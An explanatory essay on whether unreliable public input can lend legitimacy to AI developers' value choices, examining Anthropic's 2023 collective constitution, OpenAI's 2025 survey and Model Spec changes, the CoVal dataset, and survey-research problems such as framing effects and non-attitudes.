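# Whether unreliable public input still confers legitimacy on AI value choices

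## Public consultations on AI values, legitimacy and reliability

Companies that build AI language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have to make value choices, which are decisions about how a model should behave on matters where reasonable people disagree. They decide, for example, whether a model will write erotica for an adult who asks for it, take a side on abortion, or help with a joke about a religion. Some developers have put these choices to the public in consultations. The sponsor, which pays for and designs the consultation, is usually the developer itself. Developers have then cited the answers in support of their rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for instance, presents changes to the company's rules as a response to a survey of about 1,000 people, and lists "increasing legitimacy" among the aims of the work.

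Answers to a survey depend partly on how the sponsor asks. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1948 American experiment in which 37% of respondents agreed that the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. Among respondents who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% agreed that the United States should admit communist ones. A government could therefore have cited public support for keeping communist reporters out or for letting them in, depending on whether it asked the other question first. Few experiments produce so large a difference. When researchers repeated this one decades later in 36 samples, the effect was statistically significant in only about a third of them, although the pooled data showed it clearly.

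A rule for an AI model could rest on the same sort of accident. Suppose a developer asks whether its model should write speeches for an extremist party, and most people say no. If the developer had first asked whether the model should write speeches for the party each respondent supports, most might then have said yes to the extremist speeches. In either case, the developer could cite a survey to support its rule. Whether such unreliable input can still help give the developer the right to make the rule depends on the purpose of consulting people and on the kind of unreliability involved.

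### Rulebooks and training

A rulebook is a document of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, is meant mainly for human readers and describes intended behaviour, sometimes a few months ahead of what current models do. It contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults that apply until a user or an outside developer asks for something else. Anthropic's rulebook, which the company calls a constitution, is written mainly for the model. Anthropic has Claude use it to write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, write replies that fit its values, and rank possible replies. The company can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

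Models also learn from human ratings, with or without a rulebook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the language model so its replies score highly with the reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it.

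Neither a written constitution nor human ratings settle who should choose the values. A committee of philosophers or a citizens' assembly could write a constitution. Human ratings look democratic because ordinary people supply them, but the developer may have hired those people to apply criteria that experts wrote. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of getting a model to follow constraints from the normative problem of deciding what the constraints should be. Public consultation tries to address the normative problem.

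### The four steps of a consultation

The sponsor recruits participants, asks them for their views, aggregates the answers and translates the result into rules. Its decisions at every step can change the outcome.

A sponsor can recruit participants through an open invitation, a paid online panel or a random draw from a population, and these methods bring in different people. The sponsor also chooses whether to ask about abstract principles or concrete cases, and which cases to use. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it had selected in advance shaped the feedback it received. The sponsor then has to combine many answers into one. If it uses a majority vote, it will adopt a principle with 55% support, but if it looks for agreement between opposed groups, it may drop that principle.

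Turning participants' responses into rules often requires more inference than any other step in a consultation. For example, a participant may prefer one reply about vaccines to three others without saying what rule should govern medical controversies in general. Someone at the company, or another AI model, has to infer a rule from many such choices, and participants may never see the wording. Even a faultless survey can therefore produce a rule that its participants would have rejected.

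### Two meanings of legitimacy

Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whether or not they accept it. A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy when the people affected believe it is entitled to decide. The best-known account of perceived legitimacy is the sociologist Max Weber's. He held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have faith in it, out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Philosophers more often ask about normative legitimacy, and they disagree about what it requires. John Rawls mainly asked what justifies coercive power. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves.

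An institution can be legitimate without being seen as legitimate, and the reverse is also possible. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the examples of Volkswagen and Enron, which the public considered upstanding until their misconduct came to light. Public belief in them was no evidence that they deserved it. A mayor who wins a clean election, by contrast, has the right to govern even if half the town wrongly believes the count was rigged. A consultation could likewise persuade people that a developer is entitled to choose a model's values when it is not, or give the developer some entitlement to do so that nobody notices.

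Stone and Mittelstadt expect perceived legitimacy and actual entitlement to diverge more than usual with automated systems, because people stop re-examining services they depend on daily, computation seems objective, and firms keep the workings secret. They still think perceived legitimacy matters, because a company that needs public support has to respond when it starts to lose it. Campaigners against sweatshops used this pressure on Nike and Apple.

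A private company's need for legitimacy is less obvious than a state's. Stone and Mittelstadt apply the requirement to anyone who can unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and they want a new justification when software creates a new power of this kind. Steingrüber and Baum consider a milder case, a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. On their analysis, the refusal coerces the user only if the user can't easily get the meat another way, such as through another company's assistant, so the need to justify a model's values to its users grows as alternatives disappear.

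### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists also classify legitimacy by its source. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the terms to Fritz Scharpf, who distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part, as when officials in a democracy hold power because voters gave it to them. Output legitimacy comes from how good the results are. Defenders of the European Union, whose link to voters is partly indirect, appealed to output legitimacy by citing achievements such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how the process runs between participation and result. In a consultation on AI, recruitment affects input legitimacy, the handling of questions and answers affects throughput legitimacy, and the quality of the resulting rule determines output legitimacy.

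People do not necessarily value these sources separately. In a laboratory experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it as a tax, which went to one of ten organisations, picked by default in a random draw. Participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote, and they paid more when the voting rule gave them more influence. Most also believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his co-authors concluded that people wanted input mainly as a way to get the output they preferred. The participants were mostly students choosing among charities, so the result may not carry over to value choices about AI. But it suggests caution when people say they want to be consulted, since they may expect the consultation to go their way.

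### What legitimacy is often confused with

Writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with other good qualities. Stone and Mittelstadt find that some treat it as public acceptance, while others equate it with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. For instance, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that limits on a system's predictive accuracy can undermine its legitimacy, and Calo and Citron make a similar argument about the expertise of the officials who use it. Stone and Mittelstadt think these writers describe how someone uses power but leave open who should hold it. For example, you might manage a friend's money better than your friend does and still have no right to take control of it.

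On Raz's account, serving people well is part of what makes an authority legitimate, so accuracy and expertise would contribute directly to its legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this view because they think good results do not answer the objection to being ruled by someone else. If they are right, a developer could measure public opinion perfectly, write rules to match, and still have to explain why it was entitled to make the choice. Accuracy would remain essential to the narrower claim that the rules reflect what the public values.

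### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the difference using raters who judge whether a reply is "helpful". One rater takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The ratings are reliable if each rater gives the same score every time, but their average is not a valid measure of helpfulness because it mixes three different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should settle whether answers express preferences at all before debating how to combine them.

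Doubts about the reliability of public input come from decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He inferred that they had no opinion on it and had answered anyway, giving what is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a view the person forms while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should discuss a user's religion may think of privacy on one occasion and of comfort on another, and answer accordingly. Both considerations are real, but how much each affects the answer depends on how the question is asked.

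Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that every answer is like this. Raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. The problem is most likely to arise with abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, which are the usual subject of consultations on AI values.

### Four ways the answers can go wrong

*Random instability* occurs when the same person answers the same question differently on different occasions, in no consistent direction. A rater may score a model's reply to a simple greeting as excellent one day and poor the next. A greeting gives the rater little to have a preference about, so the change reveals nothing about the rater's values.

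A *framing effect* is a consistent shift in answers caused by changes in wording, order or answer options that leave the substance unchanged. In a 1941 article, Donald Rugg reported asking half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. The CBS News survey director Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports that 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. "Forbid" may sound harsher, and people without a strong opinion may endorse neither verb. A developer may therefore find less support for banning its model from writing insults if it asks whether to forbid this than if it asks whether to allow it. Frankovic adds that such large gaps are the exception. In a 1989 American experiment about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it.

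Framing can also change answers in some countries but not others. Silber and colleagues asked 23,370 people in eleven countries whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against religion or "allowed the freedom to speak" against it. The word "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. In an international consultation, a wording effect like this could make national publics look further apart than they are.

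*Sampling skew* is a difference between the people consulted and the people whose views the sponsor claims to represent. OpenAI recruited internationally but required participants to read English, which it lists as one source of selection bias. People who cannot read English are also affected by the model's defaults, and careful wording would not have included them in the survey.

*Real change of view* is a different problem, because the person has made no mistake. A participant may think that a chatbot should play a romantic partner on request, then change their mind after watching a relative grow dependent on such a chatbot. Both answers were sincere, but the first no longer reflects the participant's view.

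When people change their answers, the answers alone do not show whether the change is real or random instability. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. A person who switches patients may be tired, or may have concluded after more thought that a patient's past drinking should not count. The researchers want AI developers to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Even for a real change, they leave open whether a model should follow the earlier view, the later one or some combination.

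### Reasons for consulting anyway

Supporters of public consultation offer three justifications for it. The measurement justification is that consultation shows developers what people value, so they can write rules to match. The fairness justification is that people who must live with a value choice deserve an equal say in it, whether or not their say improves the result. The accountability justification is that consulting and responding in public makes developers answer for their choices. Sceptics argue that a consultation justifies little if the developer designs it, pays for it and may ignore the results, because the developer keeps the same power as before.

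## What developers asked, what they changed and what they claimed

Developers began consulting the public about value choices in 2023. That May, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for teams to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Later that year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025, revised its rulebook, and in January 2026 published a dataset built from their answers. Both companies presented the results as bringing their models closer to what the public wants. Some of the data support that claim, but how strongly depends on design details that the headlines leave out.

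### Anthropic's consultation in 2023

Anthropic worked on a public consultation with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the consultation and the resulting model. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tracking tools did not allow the team to match on race.

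The team also screened for familiarity with AI. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had attracted spam. The team assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with friends or family, so the screen probably removed a good part of that 58% as well. The final sample resembled the US population on four characteristics but was more interested in AI.

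Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. They did not talk to each other. In the instructions, the team invited them to help pick rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and told them they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

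The team wrote 21 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. Seven came from the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude. Others were meant to provoke disagreement, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds affected the outcome much, since participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. But the seeds did show participants what a proper statement looked like. In pilots without them, people had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

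Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a constitution would not give the model a way to report crimes. That is a sensible reason, but it means the team could exclude a participant's opinion for not fitting the training method.

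The published totals are slightly inconsistent. The team reports an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. The two opinion groups described below add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the reported sample. Neither discrepancy is large enough to overturn a finding, but readers cannot tell from the paper exactly how many people's votes counted.

### How votes became principles

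The team chose statements by group-aware consensus, a score that rewards agreement between people who usually vote differently. A simple majority vote would have let a large bloc outvote a small one on every statement. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, with 708 people in group A and 386 in group B. These clusters do not necessarily match any party, race or age group.

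The score for a statement *s* is the product, over all the groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

With two groups, the score is the product of their agreement rates. It is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if any group has nobody who agrees. Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

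The team's cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.720 and fails. With 81% in the second group, it scores 0.729 and becomes a principle.

That distinction is fine relative to the number of votes available. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 surviving statements, each statement would have received about 140, roughly 49 of them from group B. One member of group B who clicked "agree" instead of "pass" would then have raised the group's agreement rate by about two percentage points, which could have carried a borderline statement into the constitution. Borderline statements were common, because the median score was 0.70, just under the cut-off.

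The team counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written earlier in 2023, then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. The cut-off of 0.723 was the score of the last statement included and did not reflect a view about how much agreement a principle needs. Huang and colleagues explain that training was more likely to work on a document of similar length, and that they wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly. They also say there was no "true" threshold to aim for. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, this method would have given the public fewer principles.

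The team then merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions that the training method could use. During training, a model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a minimum standard, which the participants had endorsed, into an instruction to always prefer more respect over less. The team also gave every principle equal weight, although participants surely cared about some more than others, and left the model to settle conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues list both choices among the work's limitations.

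### What the public constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, with one principle about adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what the model should avoid.

To see whether these differences mattered, the team trained two models that were identical except for the constitution. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The clearest difference was in social bias. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information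 to answer. The reduction was comparatively large for disability.

Huang and colleagues conclude that public participation can reduce bias without lowering performance. Their experiment supports the claim that the public's text produced a less biased model than Anthropic's text. It is weaker evidence about the effect of participation, because it compared two documents rather than two ways of writing one. If Anthropic's staff had added a line about disability themselves, the model might have improved just as much.

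Another result casts some doubt on the idea that the model had absorbed the public's values. The team compared both models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model matched every group slightly worse than the standard one did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. If so, following the participants' principles made the model less like them. A developer that says its model "reflects public values" should therefore specify whether the model follows the public's rules for chatbots or shares the public's opinions.

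The team had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, so it offers examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave a long explanation of why scientists accept that it happened, while the standard model refused to answer. Such examples show that the constitutions had some effect in the expected direction, but they can't show that the public model follows the 95 ideas the public chose.

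### Measurement and equal say in the same paper

Huang and colleagues justify the consultation on grounds of measurement and fairness. They tried to edit as little as possible so that the final principles would be a valid measure of what people prefer. On fairness, they follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. They present their process as such a procedure because "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote".

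The two justifications can conflict. Screening out people who did not follow AI news gave the team cleaner data, which helps measurement, but it denied those people any say. Group-aware consensus involves a similar trade-off. Everyone could vote equally, but where the two groups agreed at similar rates, a vote in the group of 386 moved the score nearly twice as far as a vote in the group of 708. There are good arguments for protecting a minority in this way, but they are also arguments against giving every vote equal weight.

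The paper's most optimistic claim is that participants largely agreed on how chatbots should behave, and that public input might "transcend partisan divides". The team based this on a divisiveness score for each statement, calculated as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. A statement with 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing scores 0.25, which was also the median.

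Many of the participants' statements, however, are ones that hardly anybody would reject, such as that the AI should be fair, be good and not hurt humans. Huang and colleagues concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it, and that showing participants examples of model behaviour would have helped. The agreement is real, but it is more secure on the wording of principles than on how the model should behave. For example, two people can both vote for impartiality when one thinks it means presenting both sides of a dispute about vaccines and the other thinks it means stating the medical evidence.

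They are more careful in their ethics statement. They acknowledge the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy or public will" to justify a model's principles, and say they want to avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the American public. They did not analyse the answers by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. As a result, readers cannot tell from the paper whether, for instance, older and younger people supported the same principles.

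They also suggest that discussion among participants might have produced more considered views. Meta tried this in October 2023, when it held a forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the subject in small groups and questioned experts before giving their final answers.

The public constitution shaped a research model but had much less effect on Anthropic's products, although the consultation's instructions had promised participants a direct influence on "our AI chatbot". In the model card for Claude 3, the technical document released with the model in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts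 and earlier Claude models, which is different from consulting the public.

### OpenAI's path to a survey

OpenAI began by funding ten outside teams to design public consultations. In January 2024 it reported on their work, in which some teams had found that public opinion could change from day to day, and said it would form its own team to continue. When it released a new version of the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

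The main survey followed in August 2025. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained the ranking, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI had AI models write the replies, with instructions to cover a range of realistic opinions about the best way to answer.

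This design avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's, because a participant who ranks four actual replies to a question about vaccines has to decide what impartiality means in practice. But it has the opposite weakness, because OpenAI had to infer rules from the rankings. The participants did not read the Model Spec or vote on any change to it.

### What 80% of people agreed with

OpenAI announced the results with the line "We found they largely agree with the Spec" and reported agreement of about 80%. Participants had not read the Spec, so OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same four replies according to it. The 80% is how often, on average, participants agreed with the model's rankings.

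OpenAI refers to the participants' choices as pairwise preferences. If it also counted agreement pair by pair, an average of 80% means that participants agreed with the model on nearly five of the six pairs that four replies make. That is well above the three pairs on which two people ranking at random would agree, on average. The prompts were meant to be contentious, so agreement on everyday requests might be higher.

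The harder problem is that agreement was measured against one model's interpretation of the Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI gives the example of an instruction that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". One reader might take that to favour a one-sided essay when a user asks for one, while another might prefer an essay that also mentions the opposing case. OpenAI says that a different model could produce different rankings from the same text.

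OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model could therefore agree with participants because the Spec matches their values, or because it had already learned which replies people tend to like. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would help to separate these explanations. Without such a comparison, it is unknown how much the Spec contributed to the 80% agreement between the model and participants.

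The average also obscures how much agreement between people and the model varied by subject. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These last three are the subjects on which a developer would most want to cite public support.

### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI focused on where participants and the ranking model disagreed most, and tried two ways of turning those disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and checked whether the ranking model agreed with participants more often when it used that wording. In the manual method, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported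 those changes.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated method is cheaper to run on large numbers of answers, but it is circular because the ranking model judges whether a proposal has improved matters, so a proposal can pass because it suits the way that model reads.

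Neither method included going back to the participants. OpenAI says it did not validate the final proposals with them and that its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". It also doubts whether a process with many automated parts can provide enough legitimacy, because people find such parts hard to interpret. Companies rarely raise this doubt about a project whose stated aims include legitimacy. The doubt is fair, because a participant who wanted to know why their ranking led to a certain rule would have to trace it through one language model's judgment of another's proposal.

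OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI had already intended but had worded badly in the Spec, from changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It also said that changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had the best chance of influencing the defaults, which individual users could already change for themselves. That influence still matters because most users keep the defaults.

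### What OpenAI adopted and what it did not

OpenAI said it had adopted some changes, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Two trade website articles, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give matching summaries of three of the decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
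| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, including content about a particular politician or party | Adopted | The earlier wording allowed "general" persuasive content and left this unclear |
| Allow political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

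In the adopted case, OpenAI clarified a permission it had more or less given already. In the other two, a large part of the public wanted the model to do something it was not yet doing, and OpenAI declined or deferred the change. These decisions suggest that the consultation did more to improve the wording of OpenAI's policies than to change them, although three decisions are a small basis for a general conclusion.

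OpenAI's reasons for the refusals deserve to be taken seriously. It points out that its survey asked for individual preferences on specific prompts without asking people to consider wider social effects. A person who ranks one persuasive message written for one voter sees a harmless piece of writing and misses the danger that millions of such messages pose to elections. OpenAI also says participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on the model. But OpenAI chose that design, and the August survey can't show whether the public would still have disagreed with the company if it had explained the risks and asked again.

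### What happened to the rulebook afterwards

OpenAI had promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec, which it published sixteen days later. Its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 mention clearer language about the confidentiality of hidden instructions, "as well as several other improvements based on public input" from the collective alignment process. The sentence does not identify the other improvements or make clear whether public input influenced the confidentiality rules. It is one item on a list mostly about AI agents, levels of authority and the model's personality.

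The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away. This matches what the researcher had inferred from survey participants. It also includes an example in which the model should agree to write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation. A note to the example permits criticism of pseudoscience, one of the subjects on which participants and the ranking model had differed.

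Neither match proves that the survey caused the change. OpenAI was rewriting its guidance on mental health at the same time for other reasons, and it credits mental health experts with guiding an update to its models that month. Unless a developer marks each changed passage with its origin, outsiders can see only that a rule agrees with a survey result, not whether public input influenced the rule.

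The October Spec left the rule on erotica unchanged. The model could write it only in contexts such as science, history, news or art, and only OpenAI could override the rule. In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec appeared in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. So the company knew about the demand a year before the survey. The survey added evidence that people who don't write to OpenAI shared it.

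OpenAI's usage policies also restrict what customers may do with political content the model writes under the Spec. In an undated explanation of its campaigning policy, OpenAI prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even when a human reviews them first. This is consistent with the refusal to allow tailored content. The policy also bars customers from using OpenAI's products to create campaign emails and text messages for mass distribution. The adopted change lets the model write a speech in favour of a named candidate, but the candidate's staff could still break OpenAI's rules by using the model to turn it into a mailing.

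OpenAI's notes on later versions of the Spec, from October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, do not mention the collective alignment process. They describe changes on well-being, teenage users and how the model should handle false premises. But in March 2026 OpenAI said that many changes since the first Spec had come from public feedback, gathered through feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". People who fill in a feedback form choose themselves, usually because something annoyed them, whereas OpenAI recruited its survey participants. Because OpenAI grouped these sources together, readers cannot tell how much of the Spec came from consultation.

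OpenAI's stated aspiration in the same article is to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves by investing in collective alignment. In describing who decides, it says that anyone at the company may propose a change and that a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final text. A survey of 1,000 people whose results pass through internal review is a form of advice, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of its procedure.

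### CoVal

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more data from the August 2025 survey in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know why participants preferred one reply to another. After ranking the four replies to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that a reply might meet, such as presenting both sides, from −10 (the model should avoid it) to 10 (the model should do it). They could also write their own criteria.

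After removing unclear and irrelevant material, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt. The survey had 1,000 participants, but on average only about 17 of them provided the evidence on any one question, such as whether a model should take a side on universal basic income. Patterns across many prompts draw on more people, so they are a safer guide to a general rule.

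The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each prompt. A language model helped merge and rewrite participants' criteria for CoVal-core, with human review.

One of the prompts shows what the core version loses. A manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and avoid scolding the user. The core version omits both criteria. It tells the model to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the advantages of having women in leadership and not encourage men-only job adverts. These instructions are reasonable, but a developer that read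 only them would not learn that participants were torn between condemning the manager and staying neutral, which is the value choice that the prompt raises. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The researchers also weight the criteria they use to score a model's replies. In the full version, each criterion that a reply meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rated a criterion 5 on average, it contributes 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion rated only by the participant who wrote it also contributes 10 points if that person gave it the maximum rating of 10. Adding up the ratings would give the first criterion 80 points and the second 10. The fourth root lets unusual ideas still affect the score, which suits a dataset meant to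 show the range of opinion but would be strange in a vote.

Hitzig and colleagues claim less for this work than OpenAI claimed for the survey in August. They say that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, that other prompts, populations or methods of aggregation would produce different results, and that a higher score does not always mean a better reply. In a follow-up study, the scores predicted better than chance which replies people preferred, which is consistent with these limits. They present the dataset as a tool for diagnosing models and studying disagreement, and announce no change to the Model Spec based on it. They released the raw criteria and ratings partly so that others could combine them differently. A critic who thinks the fourth root gives too much weight to one enthusiastic participant can replace it and see which replies then score highest.

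## The case for consultation as measurement

A developer that does not ask people what they value has to guess. Even imperfect surveys are useful if they are more accurate than those guesses, because a model built on them will serve people better. Steingrüber and Baum set out the underlying argument that people know better than ethicists or other experts what is good for them, so they will probably be better off if they help choose a model's rules. Experts may also have biases that disadvantage certain groups, whose members are unlikely to vote against themselves. Participants in Anthropic's consultation, for instance, supported a principle about disability that the company later added to its own rulebook.

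Steingrüber and Baum think this argument still needs much more work. Its defenders have to show that experts make such mistakes and that the public would not make similar ones. They also have to account for cases where people seem to vote against their own interests, and Steingrüber and Baum suggest Brexit as an example. It is easier to argue that one consultation improved a model than that consultations usually do. Still, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, by the political scientists Page and Shapiro (1988), points out that anybody who doubts that people can judge their own interests has to say who would judge them better.

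### Validity before aggregation

Researchers who try to align AI with human values often do not specify what they are measuring. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most do not define values and instead rely heavily on preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to check that people have preferences, and that the task captures them, before assuming that combining the answers recovers the true signal. Researchers have argued at length about this last assumption, particularly about whether to average away disagreement or preserve it. Anthropic's choice of group-aware consensus over a majority vote, for example, matters only if the votes express views.

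The assumptions hold fairly well when people agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and face a task that does not distort those views. Not all answers meet these conditions, so Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of answer, each of which a developer should handle differently.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Signal about values | How to handle it |
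|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the questions and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task | None | Fix the task or screen participants |
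| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps a loosely formed one | Strongest | Train on it and preserve disagreement between people |

To sort answers into these types, a sponsor has to repeat some questions later, reword others, change the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. An answer that changes when the sponsor repeats a question word for word may be a non-attitude, while one that changes with the wording is more likely to be a constructed preference. The content matters too, since erratic ratings of a greeting suggest a non-attitude, but erratic ratings of a neutral reply about a controversial celebrity may come from two reasonable ways of judging it. Repeating every question would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated questions would help.

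They don't want developers to discard every unstable answer. If someone picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train a model on that preference. It is a problem when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as which reply came first.

These tests don't detect when a participant consistently reads a word such as "respectful" in an unintended way, so the sponsor also needs interviews or comparisons between groups. The tests also don't distinguish participants who changed their minds after consideration from those whose answers changed at random.

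### Whether errors cancel out

A defender of consultation can accept that individual answers are unreliable and still trust the total. If about as many people wrongly answer yes as wrongly answer no, their errors cancel out. Page and Shapiro found support for this in American opinion surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s. Of 1,128 policy questions that pollsters asked more than once, 58% showed no significant change in overall opinion, which generally meant a change of less than six percentage points. Of the 173 questions repeated often enough to check whether opinion swung back and forth, only 18% showed such swings.

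Page and Shapiro explain these results by arguing that random errors cancel out across many people, as do temporary changes of opinion in opposite directions. Totals would also be stable if everyone answered at random, since a thousand coin flips produce nearly the same total every time. But random answers would not explain why, as Page and Shapiro note, only some questions had lopsided majorities and answers on related policies fitted together.

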